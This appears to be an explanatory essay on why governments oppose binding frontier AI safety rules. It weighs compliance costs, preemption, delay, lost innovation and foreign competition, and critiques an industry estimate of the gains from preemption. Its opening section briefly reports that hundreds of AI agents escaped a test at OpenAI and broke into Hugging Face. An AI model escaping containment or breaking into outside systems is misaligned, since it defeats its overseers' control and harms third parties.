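# Why governments oppose binding AI safety rules: harm to industry and doubts about the danger

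## What a binding safety measure is, and the two kinds of reason for opposing one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. Lawmakers often identify these models by how much computation was used to train them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

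Most proposals for frontier safety laws aim at catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm such as mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is the extreme case. No AI system has yet caused harm of that size, but smaller incidents have made the question urgent. In July 2026 more than 700 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic reported similar events in its own tests, according to the Portuguese news report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026).

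A binding safety measure is a legal duty on AI developers to reduce or disclose serious risks, backed by a penalty or an order. A voluntary commitment is a developer's safety promise that no authority can enforce as such. The two can have nearly the same content. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, large AI companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Several bills would make much of this compulsory, but the accord has no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump described it as "morally binding" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). A consumer-protection agency might pursue a company that misled the public about its safety practices, but the offence would be the deception, which a company that openly dropped its promise would not have committed.

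### The forms, from light to heavy

The lightest binding measure requires a developer to publish a safety plan that explains how it assesses and reduces serious risks. California's SB 53 requires this of the largest frontier developers. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and carries a maximum penalty of $1 million, according to Mills (2026) in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. Developers still largely decide how strict their plans are, so a company can publish a fairly weak one, follow it and stay within the law.

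The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports. According to ECO, she also said that her officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This limits reporting rules, since developers can only report incidents they notice.

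In an independent audit, outsiders check the model or check whether the company does what it claims to do. The closest requirement in force is again European. Virkkunen said that developers of very capable models must have external experts test those models. Testing a model is narrower than auditing a company's whole safety process, and the best examples of these fuller audits are still bills and voluntary promises.

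A power to halt lets an authority stop the development, release or use of a model it considers too dangerous. The Commission has held a version of this power since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, 3% is $600 million, several hundred times the Californian maximum. But the Commission's power covers only the European market, so a company that lost access to it could go on training the same model in the United States. An American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according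 to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Under preclearance, a developer may not release a model until an authority has approved it. Drug regulators work this way. Among AI rules, China's come closest. Since 2023 Chinese regulators have made companies pass a security assessment and register before they launch chatbots to the public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes an industry already subject to strict content controls and a licensing regime. The regulators built that system mainly to control what chatbots tell people, so it illustrates the legal form of preclearance more than its use to prevent catastrophe.

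The strictest measure is a ban. The EU has a narrow one: since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A ban on frontier development is still only a proposal. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligence (roughly, AI that exceeds human abilities) and pause advanced development until Congress sets up a federal safety agency.

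This ranking is based on how much each measure restricts what a developer may build and release, not on how much danger it removes. It is only a rough ranking of burdens, because a power to halt that nobody ever uses may burden a company less than a yearly audit.

### Opposing one rule, opposing state rules and opposing all rules

"The government opposes AI regulation" is therefore seldom an exact description. A government can reject preclearance but accept incident reporting, and many positions are mixed in this way.

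Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is a state body that tests frontier models, but it depends on the voluntary cooperation of the companies that make them. A committee of MPs has asked for a statute and a separate regulator that could pause risky training and prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers have so far taken a smaller step. On 19 October 2026 they tabled an amendment on AI incidents to a cyber security bill, with secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

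The scope of that amendment is disputed. Miller, in *Cyber security*, writing from a company that monitors AI agents, reads it as a power to gather information after a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, with near misses left to voluntary reports. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a broad discretion to inspect and test developers anywhere in the world and to impose sanctions on them. Secondary legislation will probably settle the matter. But even on Smith's account, building a frontier model would not bring a developer under these powers unless an essential service, such as an energy company, depended on the model.

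In the United States, much of the argument is about who may make the rules. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, whether or not the federal law sets its own duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have suspended those laws without creating a federal safety duty to replace them. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed that December, directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also have blocked some state rules, but it included federal duties. One of its sponsors is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive.

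Two speakers on a December 2026 panel took positions that do not fit easily into a camp for or against regulation. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, made the industry's case for preemption on grounds of consistency. He said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim and that what mattered was a harmonized national approach, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Taken at face value, this is an objection to having fifty rulebooks, and a single strict federal rulebook would answer it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed broad preemption and proposed that his own state require published safety protocols and incident reports, but he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

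### One inequality for all the arguments

It helps to have a common way of writing down what these people disagree about. A measure is worth adopting if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability, over some stated period, that a catastrophe happens without the measure, *r* is the fraction of that risk the measure removes, and *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens. The left side is the loss the measure can be expected to prevent. *C* is the cost of the measure, including paperwork, lawyers, lost investment, delayed products and whatever good those products would have done.

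Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over ten years is 1 in 1,000, the measure removes a tenth of that risk, and the loss would be $50 trillion. The measure then prevents an expected loss of $5 billion. If it costs $1 billion, it passes. An opponent can overturn that result by showing that the true cost is $20 billion. It would also be enough to show that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, which shrinks the benefit to $50 million, or that the measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, which shrinks it to $500 million. (Solving for *p* instead gives the break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe above which the measure pays for itself.)

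An industry-protection argument holds that a measure costs domestic firms or the national economy too much, whatever the size of the danger, and so it raises *C*. Trump's stated reasons are largely of this kind. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market.

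People who make an unjustified-fear argument claim that the danger is absent, too unlikely or too poorly evidenced to warrant the measure. They generally assign a lower *p*, but those who object to the evidence may think that nobody can estimate *p* at all. A government then needs a rule for deciding without an estimate.

Arguments about foreign rivals involve both *r* and *C*. If a rule drives AI development or market share from a regulated country to a less regulated one (economists call this leakage), foreign developers may build the dangerous model anyway, which lowers *r*. The regulated country also loses business and perhaps military advantage, which raises *C*. The argument therefore appeals to people who take the danger seriously as well as to people who don't.

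Other objections fit the same terms. Regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit, would raise *C* by weakening competition and lower *r* by making the rules softer. The claim that voluntary commitments and existing law are enough implies a lower *p*, since *p* is the chance of catastrophe given the precautions companies already take unprompted. Someone can make that claim and still think AI is extremely dangerous in careless hands.

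The inequality compares a measure with doing nothing. To choose between two measures, a government has to compare the extra risk one of them removes with its extra cost. If audits already remove most of the risk that regulators can remove, preclearance is worth its extra cost only if removing the small remaining risk justifies it. An objection can therefore be decisive against preclearance but have almost no force against incident reporting.

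The cost of a national rule falls mainly on the country that adopts it, but a catastrophe could harm everyone. A government that counts only its own citizens' share of *L* will therefore reject some measures that would be worth adopting for the world as a whole, even if its estimates of *p* and *C* are correct.

### Why the two main reasons are independent

How dangerous AI is and how much a rule would cost are separate questions, so a government can hold any combination of views about them. It can consistently believe that AI might cause a disaster and still reject a particular licensing scheme because it thinks the scheme would wreck an industry while barely reducing the risk. It can also dismiss the danger but accept that a rule would cost little, as when a large company has to publish a safety plan. Such a government would have no reason to adopt the rule to prevent catastrophe, but it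 might still adopt it for other reasons, such as ordinary cyber security or public trust. The EU's ban on intimate-image generators, for example, did not depend on any view about catastrophe.

Refuting one argument does not refute the other, because evidence that *p* is high does not show that a rule is affordable, and evidence that compliance is cheap does not show that there is any harm to prevent.

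The two reasons are only partly independent. A large enough expected loss outweighs any finite cost, so the industry-protection argument can't literally hold whatever the size of the danger, as it is supposed to. Anyone who opposes a rule purely on grounds of cost is assuming that *p* × *r* × *L* stays below that cost, even if they never mention the danger. The estimates of cost and danger also share some evidence, since very capable AI would make a delay more expensive and would probably make accidents and misuse worse. Someone who opposes slowing AI down because they expect it to transform the economy therefore needs to explain why systems that powerful could not also do great harm. There may be a good explanation, but it isn't part of the cost argument.

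### Where four governments stand in late 2026

The United States has no federal statute that puts safety duties on frontier developers. The White House prefers self-policing, and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) calls it and its allies "lonely" in wanting acceleration without ground rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and plan to legislate, but AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed on whether to preempt the states. The EU has binding rules and has cautiously begun to use them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και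 Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Britain's government accepts the danger in strong terms. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (10 Downing Street), Prime Minister Andy Burnham warns of a "dangerous tipping point" and asks companies for transparency and other countries for an agreement, but he announces no frontier AI bill. China regulates AI heavily at home and is extending its controls. On 16 October it proposed export restrictions on advanced AI technologies and required exporters to register those technologies in the meantime, as *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) explains. It is also preparing safety standards that run from development to deployment, though *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, 2026) found no timetable for them.

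## The claim that safety rules damage domestic industry

The American government has made the industry-protection argument most prominently in a speech and an executive order. Vice President JD Vance gave the speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and opened by complaining that such conferences are usually too risk-averse, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. That complaint belongs with the argument that fear of AI is unjustified. His economic claim was that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as quoted in Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). As evidence he cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which he said meant endless legal costs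 for smaller firms, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Vance warns Europeans that heavy regulation could kill AI* (2025). The GDPR is a privacy law that covers nearly every kind of business, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier safety rules.

Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, is aimed at state laws. He objects that these laws create a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". He also objects that some of them push ideological bias into models and that some reach beyond state borders. Only the patchwork complaint is about cost, and the order doesn't estimate that cost.

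Trump's remedy is a "minimally burdensome national standard", but the order does not set one. It directs the Justice Department to sue states and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on that list become ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order also tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Such a standard could be binding, so the order does not rule out all federal safety rules. It bars Trump's advisers from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, among others. These exemptions do not include laws on catastrophic risk, which the order never mentions.

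Taken together, the speech and the order suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Complying with safety rules is expensive.
2. The expense falls hardest on small firms.
3. Different rules in different places multiply it.
4. The innovation a country loses is worth more than the harm the rules prevent.

A thoughtful defender of this argument would rely more on delay and lost innovation than on paperwork. A company can count its compliance staff, but it can't as easily estimate what it lost by releasing a product three months late, and nobody records the company that an engineer decided not to start. If those hidden losses are large, a rule can cost more than it is worth even when every official estimate of its cost is low. Claims about paperwork, delay and lost innovation therefore need separate evidence.

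### Who pays for the paperwork, and how much

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a covered developer below the revenue threshold must publish a short report on each model, with facts such as its release date and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. A developer above that threshold must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments at each release, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

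New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has the same scope as California's SB 53, with a few qualifiers such as an exemption for universities doing academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

Few start-ups could cross the computing threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, a supporter's guide to an earlier draft of the Californian bill, cites an estimate that a training run of that size cost about $70 million in mid-2024. At the time, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have completed one. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold, and the revenue test will do more to protect small developers. For now, Vance's point about smaller firms hardly applies directly to these laws.

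*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a think tank that wanted stricter rules, estimates the cost per model of complying with the EU's AI Act. The estimate is based on a European Parliament draft, chosen because it was the most burdensome version under negotiation, and not on the final Act. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, it assumes that five extra employees would spend a little over five months on internal evaluations, at a cost of about €644,000. Outside evaluators would cost another €410,000, and documentation and quality management €360,000. The total is about €1.4 million, which The Future Society puts at 0.07% of the nearly €2 billion a developer would have to invest.

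That percentage understates the burden, because the €2 billion includes chips and other hardware that a developer can use again. The same compliance cost, roughly $1.6 million, is a little over 2% of the estimated $70 million for a single training run. Revenue is probably the fairest comparison. Compliance for one model a year costs about 0.3% of revenue for a company right at the $500 million threshold, and less than 0.01% for a company with $20 billion in sales.

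The Future Society called its work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and left out the cost of precautions it thought companies would take anyway. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were fairly far off. If the true cost were ten times higher, it would be about 3% of revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, which would hurt, but still under 0.1% for the $20 billion company.

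There seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. The cost is probably lower than the European figure, because the law sets no particular safety standard and developers can meet the reporting duty with the system card (a document describing a model and its tests) that many already publish. Legislators also removed some of the more expensive parts before passing the law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

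The closest American figure comes from a rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required developers of advanced models to report to the department every quarter. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to cover at most 15 companies. That is 333 hours per company, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Three trade groups told the department that its estimate was much too low. One technology executive, whose company handles cryptocurrency payments, suggested between $570,000 and $815,500 a year per company. The top of that range is under 0.2% of $500 million.

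Rinehart, an economist critical of AI regulation, also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with the Commerce rule in its first year. Their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140. This is weak evidence, since the estimates aren't based on experience of filling in the forms, and Rinehart himself calls them "heroic". His more useful point is that nobody checks official paperwork estimates very carefully. When a federal watchdog reviewed 200 of them in 2018, it found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

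The very large cost figures in this debate are for laws other than AI safety rules. California's new privacy rules on risk assessments, cybersecurity and automated decisions could cost businesses about $3.4 billion in their first year, by the state's estimate. But they could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, and the state expected a single risk assessment to take only about $6,800 in staff time. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025) uses chatbots to estimate that a bill on automated decisions would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. The bill's definitions were so broad that a state agency warned they might cover Excel workbooks. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. That law addresses algorithmic discrimination and regulates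 ordinary businesses that use AI in decisions about people.

These may be good reasons to oppose those laws, but they barely apply to a rule for perhaps a dozen of the richest AI developers.

The premise about small firms is partly true, because some compliance costs are fixed and therefore weigh more on small projects. According to The Future Society's own figures, compliance takes 1.34% of the investment in a model that uses a hundredth of the largest model's computation, nearly twenty times the largest model's share. This supports using thresholds to exempt smaller models, but it would count against the law itself if legislators later lowered those thresholds. Small firms could also pay higher prices for the frontier models they build on, though compliance adds so little to the cost of those models that any increase would be hard to notice.

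### Fifty rulebooks and the $600 billion estimate

Conflicting rules can cost companies far more than the paperwork for each rule. If one state requires a feature that another prohibits, a company has to build two products or leave one of the markets. Companies also have to pay lawyers to study every new law, including those that turn out to require no changes. This is the best version of the patchwork argument, and it can be correct even when each law is reasonable on its own.

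The usual evidence for this claim is a count of bills. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and 131 enacted. CCIA is a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its count covers AI legislation of every kind. The data date from July 2025, before SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law, so the count includes neither of these frontier laws, though it is often used to argue against them.

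Those two laws are very similar. A developer that has written a safety framework for California has done most of the work for New York, and may already have done much of it for Europe. As *SB 53 FAQs* points out, the code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act calls for a more comprehensive framework than California does. The patchwork could still get worse if, for instance, states adopted different definitions of an incident or demanded audits to incompatible standards. A single strict federal rulebook would prevent that too.

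CCIA estimated that federal preemption of state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off from 2026 through 2035, with $39 billion coming from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from higher tax receipts.

The contract savings are simple to reconstruct. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. CCIA's own survey found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive on average, and CCIA assumes that uniform rules would increase AI adoption by 20%. A fifth of 15% is 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. The saving is proportional to the assumed 20%, for which CCIA gives no evidence. If preemption raised adoption by 2%, the saving would be $3.9 billion.

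The tax estimate has a more serious problem. CCIA takes its growth figure from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a paper from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper projects that AI will make GDP 1.5% larger by 2035, which CCIA converts to about $660 billion a year. CCIA then applies the government's usual 17.3% share of GDP to each year's gain and adds the results to get $561 billion.

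But Arnon's 1.5% is the difference between an economy with AI and one without it. CCIA labels the larger economy "GDP With Federal Preemption" and credits preemption with the whole difference. This amounts to assuming that AI will add nothing to American output for ten years if the states keep their laws. That contradicts the other half of CCIA's calculation, which assumes that preemption would raise AI adoption by only a fifth.

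The two halves are easy to make consistent. In Arnon's model the gain is proportional to adoption, so if preemption raises adoption by 20%, it accounts for a sixth of the resulting gain, or about $94 billion of the $561 billion. Adding the contract savings brings the total to about $133 billion, down from $600 billion. With a 2% effect on adoption it is about $15 billion. Arnon's "very preliminary" estimate is that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade, which is less than CCIA expects from preemption alone.

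Six months earlier, the same CCIA economist had published a figure of up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). In that paper he assumed a larger effect on each worker's productivity but did not let the economic gain build up from year to year. The November version handles that build-up better. Both versions make the same mistake about what preemption would cause, and neither separates frontier safety laws from other AI laws. It is plausible that conflicting laws slow adoption, as CCIA argues, by delaying releases, shrinking markets and creating legal risk that insurers won't cover, but this account does not support a figure anywhere near $600 billion.

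### What delay would cost

A rule that costs little to follow can still be expensive if it delays a product's release. Suppose a new model would bring in $2 billion in its first year. A month's delay would hold up about $170 million in sales, roughly a hundred times the compliance cost that The Future Society estimated. The company would make some of those sales later, but it would probably lose others, because a rival may release a better model within weeks.

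Whether a rule causes delay depends on its form. SB 53 imposes no waiting period, because a developer can publish its report at the moment of release. Incident reports don't delay release either, because they come after the event. The delay from mandatory evaluations is harder to judge. It may be close to zero if evaluators can work while the model is still in training, but it could be months if they need the finished model. In its cost estimate, The Future Society assumed more than five months of internal evaluation for the largest models and counted the salaries but not the waiting. If evaluators do need the finished model, the estimate leaves out what may be the largest cost of the rule. Preclearance delays every release, and the regulator partly controls for how long.

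Delaying a product also harms everyone who would have used it, and this is the strongest form of the industry-protection argument. In CCIA's version of the Penn Wharton projection, the annual gain from AI rises from zero in 2026 to about $660 billion in 2035. Delaying all of those gains by one year would cost the country about $660 billion over the period, because it would lose the last and largest annual gain. A one-month delay would cost about $55 billion. According to CCIA, Goldman Sachs expects a gain of $4.5 trillion a year, and on that forecast a one-month delay would cost around $375 billion.

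However, a frontier safety rule would not delay all of AI's benefits. Most of the gain in Arnon's projection comes from businesses gradually adopting AI tools, and a company still introducing last year's model loses nothing if next year's is late. But Arnon also assumes that average labour savings from AI will grow from about 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and part of that growth requires better models. Delaying new frontier models by a month would therefore cost some fraction of $55 billion, though nobody seems to have estimated that fraction. It would be larger if AI improves faster than Arnon expects, or if new models make discoveries themselves, a possibility his projection leaves out.

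### Innovation that never happens

Frontier safety laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on innovation. The best evidence comes from other regulations, some of which appear to have reduced innovation.

Two studies of the GDPR are the most relevant. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture capital deals for young technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. It found that, relative to the United States, the EU had about 18% fewer deals after the law took effect, and the average deal raised about 40% less. These differences are the effect of the law if the two markets would otherwise have moved together.

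If investors moved money from European start-ups to American ones, the comparison overstates the loss to Europe, because the same money lowered the European figures and raised the American ones. The study also covers only the first months, when firms were least sure what the law required, so some of the missing investment may have come later. Still, the effect is large, and an estimate of compliance costs would have missed it because it appeared in funding.

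*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the arrival of new apps fell by half in the quarters after GDPR took effect. Many of the apps that disappeared had little value to users. But developers cannot know in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also means losing some successful ones. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that the law cut consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run. The evidence relies heavily on timing, so other changes to the store in the same period could explain some of the fall.

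Some dispute that such results describe regulation in general. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, cites falls of 10–15% in European web traffic and data use as a warning about the AI Act. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2025), argues that applying GDPR research to the whole economy overstates the costs, because most of it covers digital markets, particularly advertising technology, where firms depend far more on personal data than firms elsewhere do. CNIL enforces the GDPR and has an interest in defending it, but it is right that most of the research covers these markets.

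A third study is about thresholds, which matter because every frontier law has one. In France, many labour regulations begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, uses administrative records of French firms and their patents. Firms just below the threshold were noticeably less likely to innovate. They also innovated less than other firms in response to rising demand for their products, apparently because a successful invention would push them over the threshold. The economists calculated that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profit and reduced economy-wide innovation by about 5.4%. The loss was almost entirely in incremental improvements. Firms trying for a radical breakthrough were hardly affected, presumably because the potential gain was large enough to justify the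 extra regulation.

Safety rules for frontier AI would almost certainly not have effects as large as the GDPR's. The GDPR reached millions of apps and firms, including one-person projects, and restricted data that many of them depended on. A law like SB 53 reaches a handful of companies and mostly requires them to describe what they are doing. The typical developer harmed in the app study was one for whom a week of legal work was not worth the trouble, and no frontier developer is in that position.

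The effect found in France would probably occur here too, but it would be smaller. A company with $490 million in revenue has little reason to avoid growing if crossing the threshold would cost it $1.6 million a year. The computing threshold is more likely to distort behavior. A developer might stop a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations. If it then found a way to get the same capability from less computation, the law would fail to cover a model it was meant to cover, which would hurt safety more than industry.

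The effect of uncertainty on investors does carry over. Venture capitalists reacted to the GDPR within months, while much about its enforcement was still unclear. A vague power to halt a model, or a threshold that an agency could lower without warning, might discourage investment in companies that the law does not yet cover. This is a reasonable argument from opponents of frontier rules, and it mainly supports writing precise statutes. California's legislators seem to have accepted part of it, because they removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the bill covered and left that decision to themselves.

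### What firms might gain from rules

Some economists think regulation can help industry instead of damaging it. In 1991 Michael Porter, a business professor at Harvard, suggested that well-designed environmental regulation could make firms more competitive. He developed the idea with Claas van der Linde in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), which argues that managers miss profitable improvements because they have limited attention and information. According to the paper, a regulation that forces them to examine their waste leads them to innovate, and sometimes the savings exceed the cost of complying.

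The weak form of the Porter hypothesis holds only that regulation leads to some innovation. The strong form adds that the gains from this innovation cover the cost of complying. The weak form has more support. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), followed American manufacturing industries over time and found that research spending rose after compliance costs rose, with little sign of more patents. Evidence for the strong form is mixed, and it is also unclear why firms would pass up profitable innovations until regulation prompted them.

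The weak form of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation spurs innovation, is quite plausible for AI. A developer that must show it can control its agents will invest in monitoring and testing, which a bank or hospital would also want before giving an agent access to its systems. Porter and van der Linde thought regulation should set a demanding goal and leave the method to the firm. SB 53 leaves the method to the firm but sets hardly any goal. A law that costs firms almost nothing to follow probably doesn't lead to much innovation either.

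A better argument is that safety rules can build trust. Customers can't easily tell a carefully tested model from a careless one. George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that when buyers can't judge quality, they won't pay extra for it, and good sellers may leave the market. A credible outside check helps careful companies charge more for their products. This argument favours audits over safety plans that companies write themselves, since a careless company can write a reassuring plan. But companies would also have a reason to buy audits voluntarily, so the argument doesn't by itself show that the state has to require them.

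Supporters of regulation also often cite market access, but they tend to overstate its importance. Complying with the AI Act gives a developer valuable access to the European market, but it would have had that access without the Act. The real benefit is to other governments, because once a company complies with the Act, a similar rule in the United States or Britain adds little to its costs.

### Weighing lost innovation against the harm prevented

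People who argue that the innovation lost to safety rules outweighs the harm prevented usually discuss only the lost innovation. Vance and Trump gave no estimate of the harm that state or European rules might prevent, and CCIA's calculation leaves it out.

Under the inequality from the previous section, whether a safety rule is worth its cost depends heavily on the type of rule. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, and ten developers each spend $5 million a year complying with a disclosure law. That is several times the estimates above, and it comes to $500 million over ten years. If the law removes 1% of the risk, it pays for itself when the chance of catastrophe over the decade is above 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that a preclearance rule removes 10% of the risk but delays all of AI's benefits by a month, at a cost of $55 billion. It pays for itself only when the chance is above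 about 1 in 90. The shares of risk removed are invented, and the assumption about delay is deliberately harsh on preclearance. But a minister who accepted these figures and put the chance at 1 in 300 should vote for the disclosure law and against preclearance.

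## The claim that other countries would gain the advantage

If one country adopts a safety rule alone, its competitors abroad may benefit. Governments make this argument in three versions. The commercial version is that foreign firms would take the market. The infant-industry version is that a country that started late needs some years without heavy rules in order to catch up. The security version is that a rival state would take the lead in a technology so important that the leader could dominate everyone else.

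European governments have mostly used the commercial and infant-industry versions of this claim, while Trump relies on the security version. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he said "Whoever wins AI, wins" in September, while the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown.

### When a rule binds foreign sellers too

Suppose a French and an American company sell similar models, and only the French one has to pay for safety tests. The American company can charge less or release its models sooner, and it will probably win customers.

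The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic report incidents to Brussels. Inside Europe, then, the French company is at no special disadvantage. It may be at a disadvantage elsewhere against a rival that doesn't sell in Europe and has skipped the tests, but compliance costs as small as those in the previous section would seldom decide who wins a customer.

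The commercial argument is stronger against rules that depend on where a developer works. If France limited the training of large models on French soil, an American company could train its model in Texas and sell it in Paris, and only the French company would be restricted.

Rules that cover every seller can even protect local firms. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming image-reading models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, the licence barred European companies from using the versions that read images. Mistral, a French developer, released an image-reading model the same month and had one fewer competitor at home. Meta objected mainly to privacy law, and European businesses lost a product they might have wanted. Still, a government that fears losing its home market to foreign firms should consider that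 strict rules sometimes keep those firms out.

### France, Germany and Italy in 2023

The infant-industry argument is that a new industry can't compete with established foreign ones until it has had time to learn, so the state should shelter it for a while. The argument is much older than AI. Alexander Hamilton made it for American factories in his *Report on Manufactures* (1791), and Friedrich List made it for German ones half a century later. John Stuart Mill accepted it in 1848, provided that the shelter was temporary and there was good reason to think the industry would later survive without it.

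Europe's infant AI company in late 2023 was Mistral, which three French researchers had founded that April. EU negotiators were close to finishing the AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models, then the usual term for large general-purpose models. In November Reuters reported, in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), that the three governments had written a joint paper opposing these duties. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would publish a model card, a document describing what its model can and can't do. There would be no penalties at first, though the EU could add some later if developers broke the code. The governments argued that the risk comes from how people use AI, not from the technology itself, so the law should regulate applications.

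Despite the word "mandatory", a code without penalties is close to a voluntary commitment.

Mistral lobbied for much the same thing. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products and not the underlying models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to the company and a shareholder. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes in *Byte by Byte* (2023) how Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha pressed governments on the law. It is hard to say how much Mistral shaped the joint position, because Germany had its own developer to protect and Italy signed without having one of similar standing.

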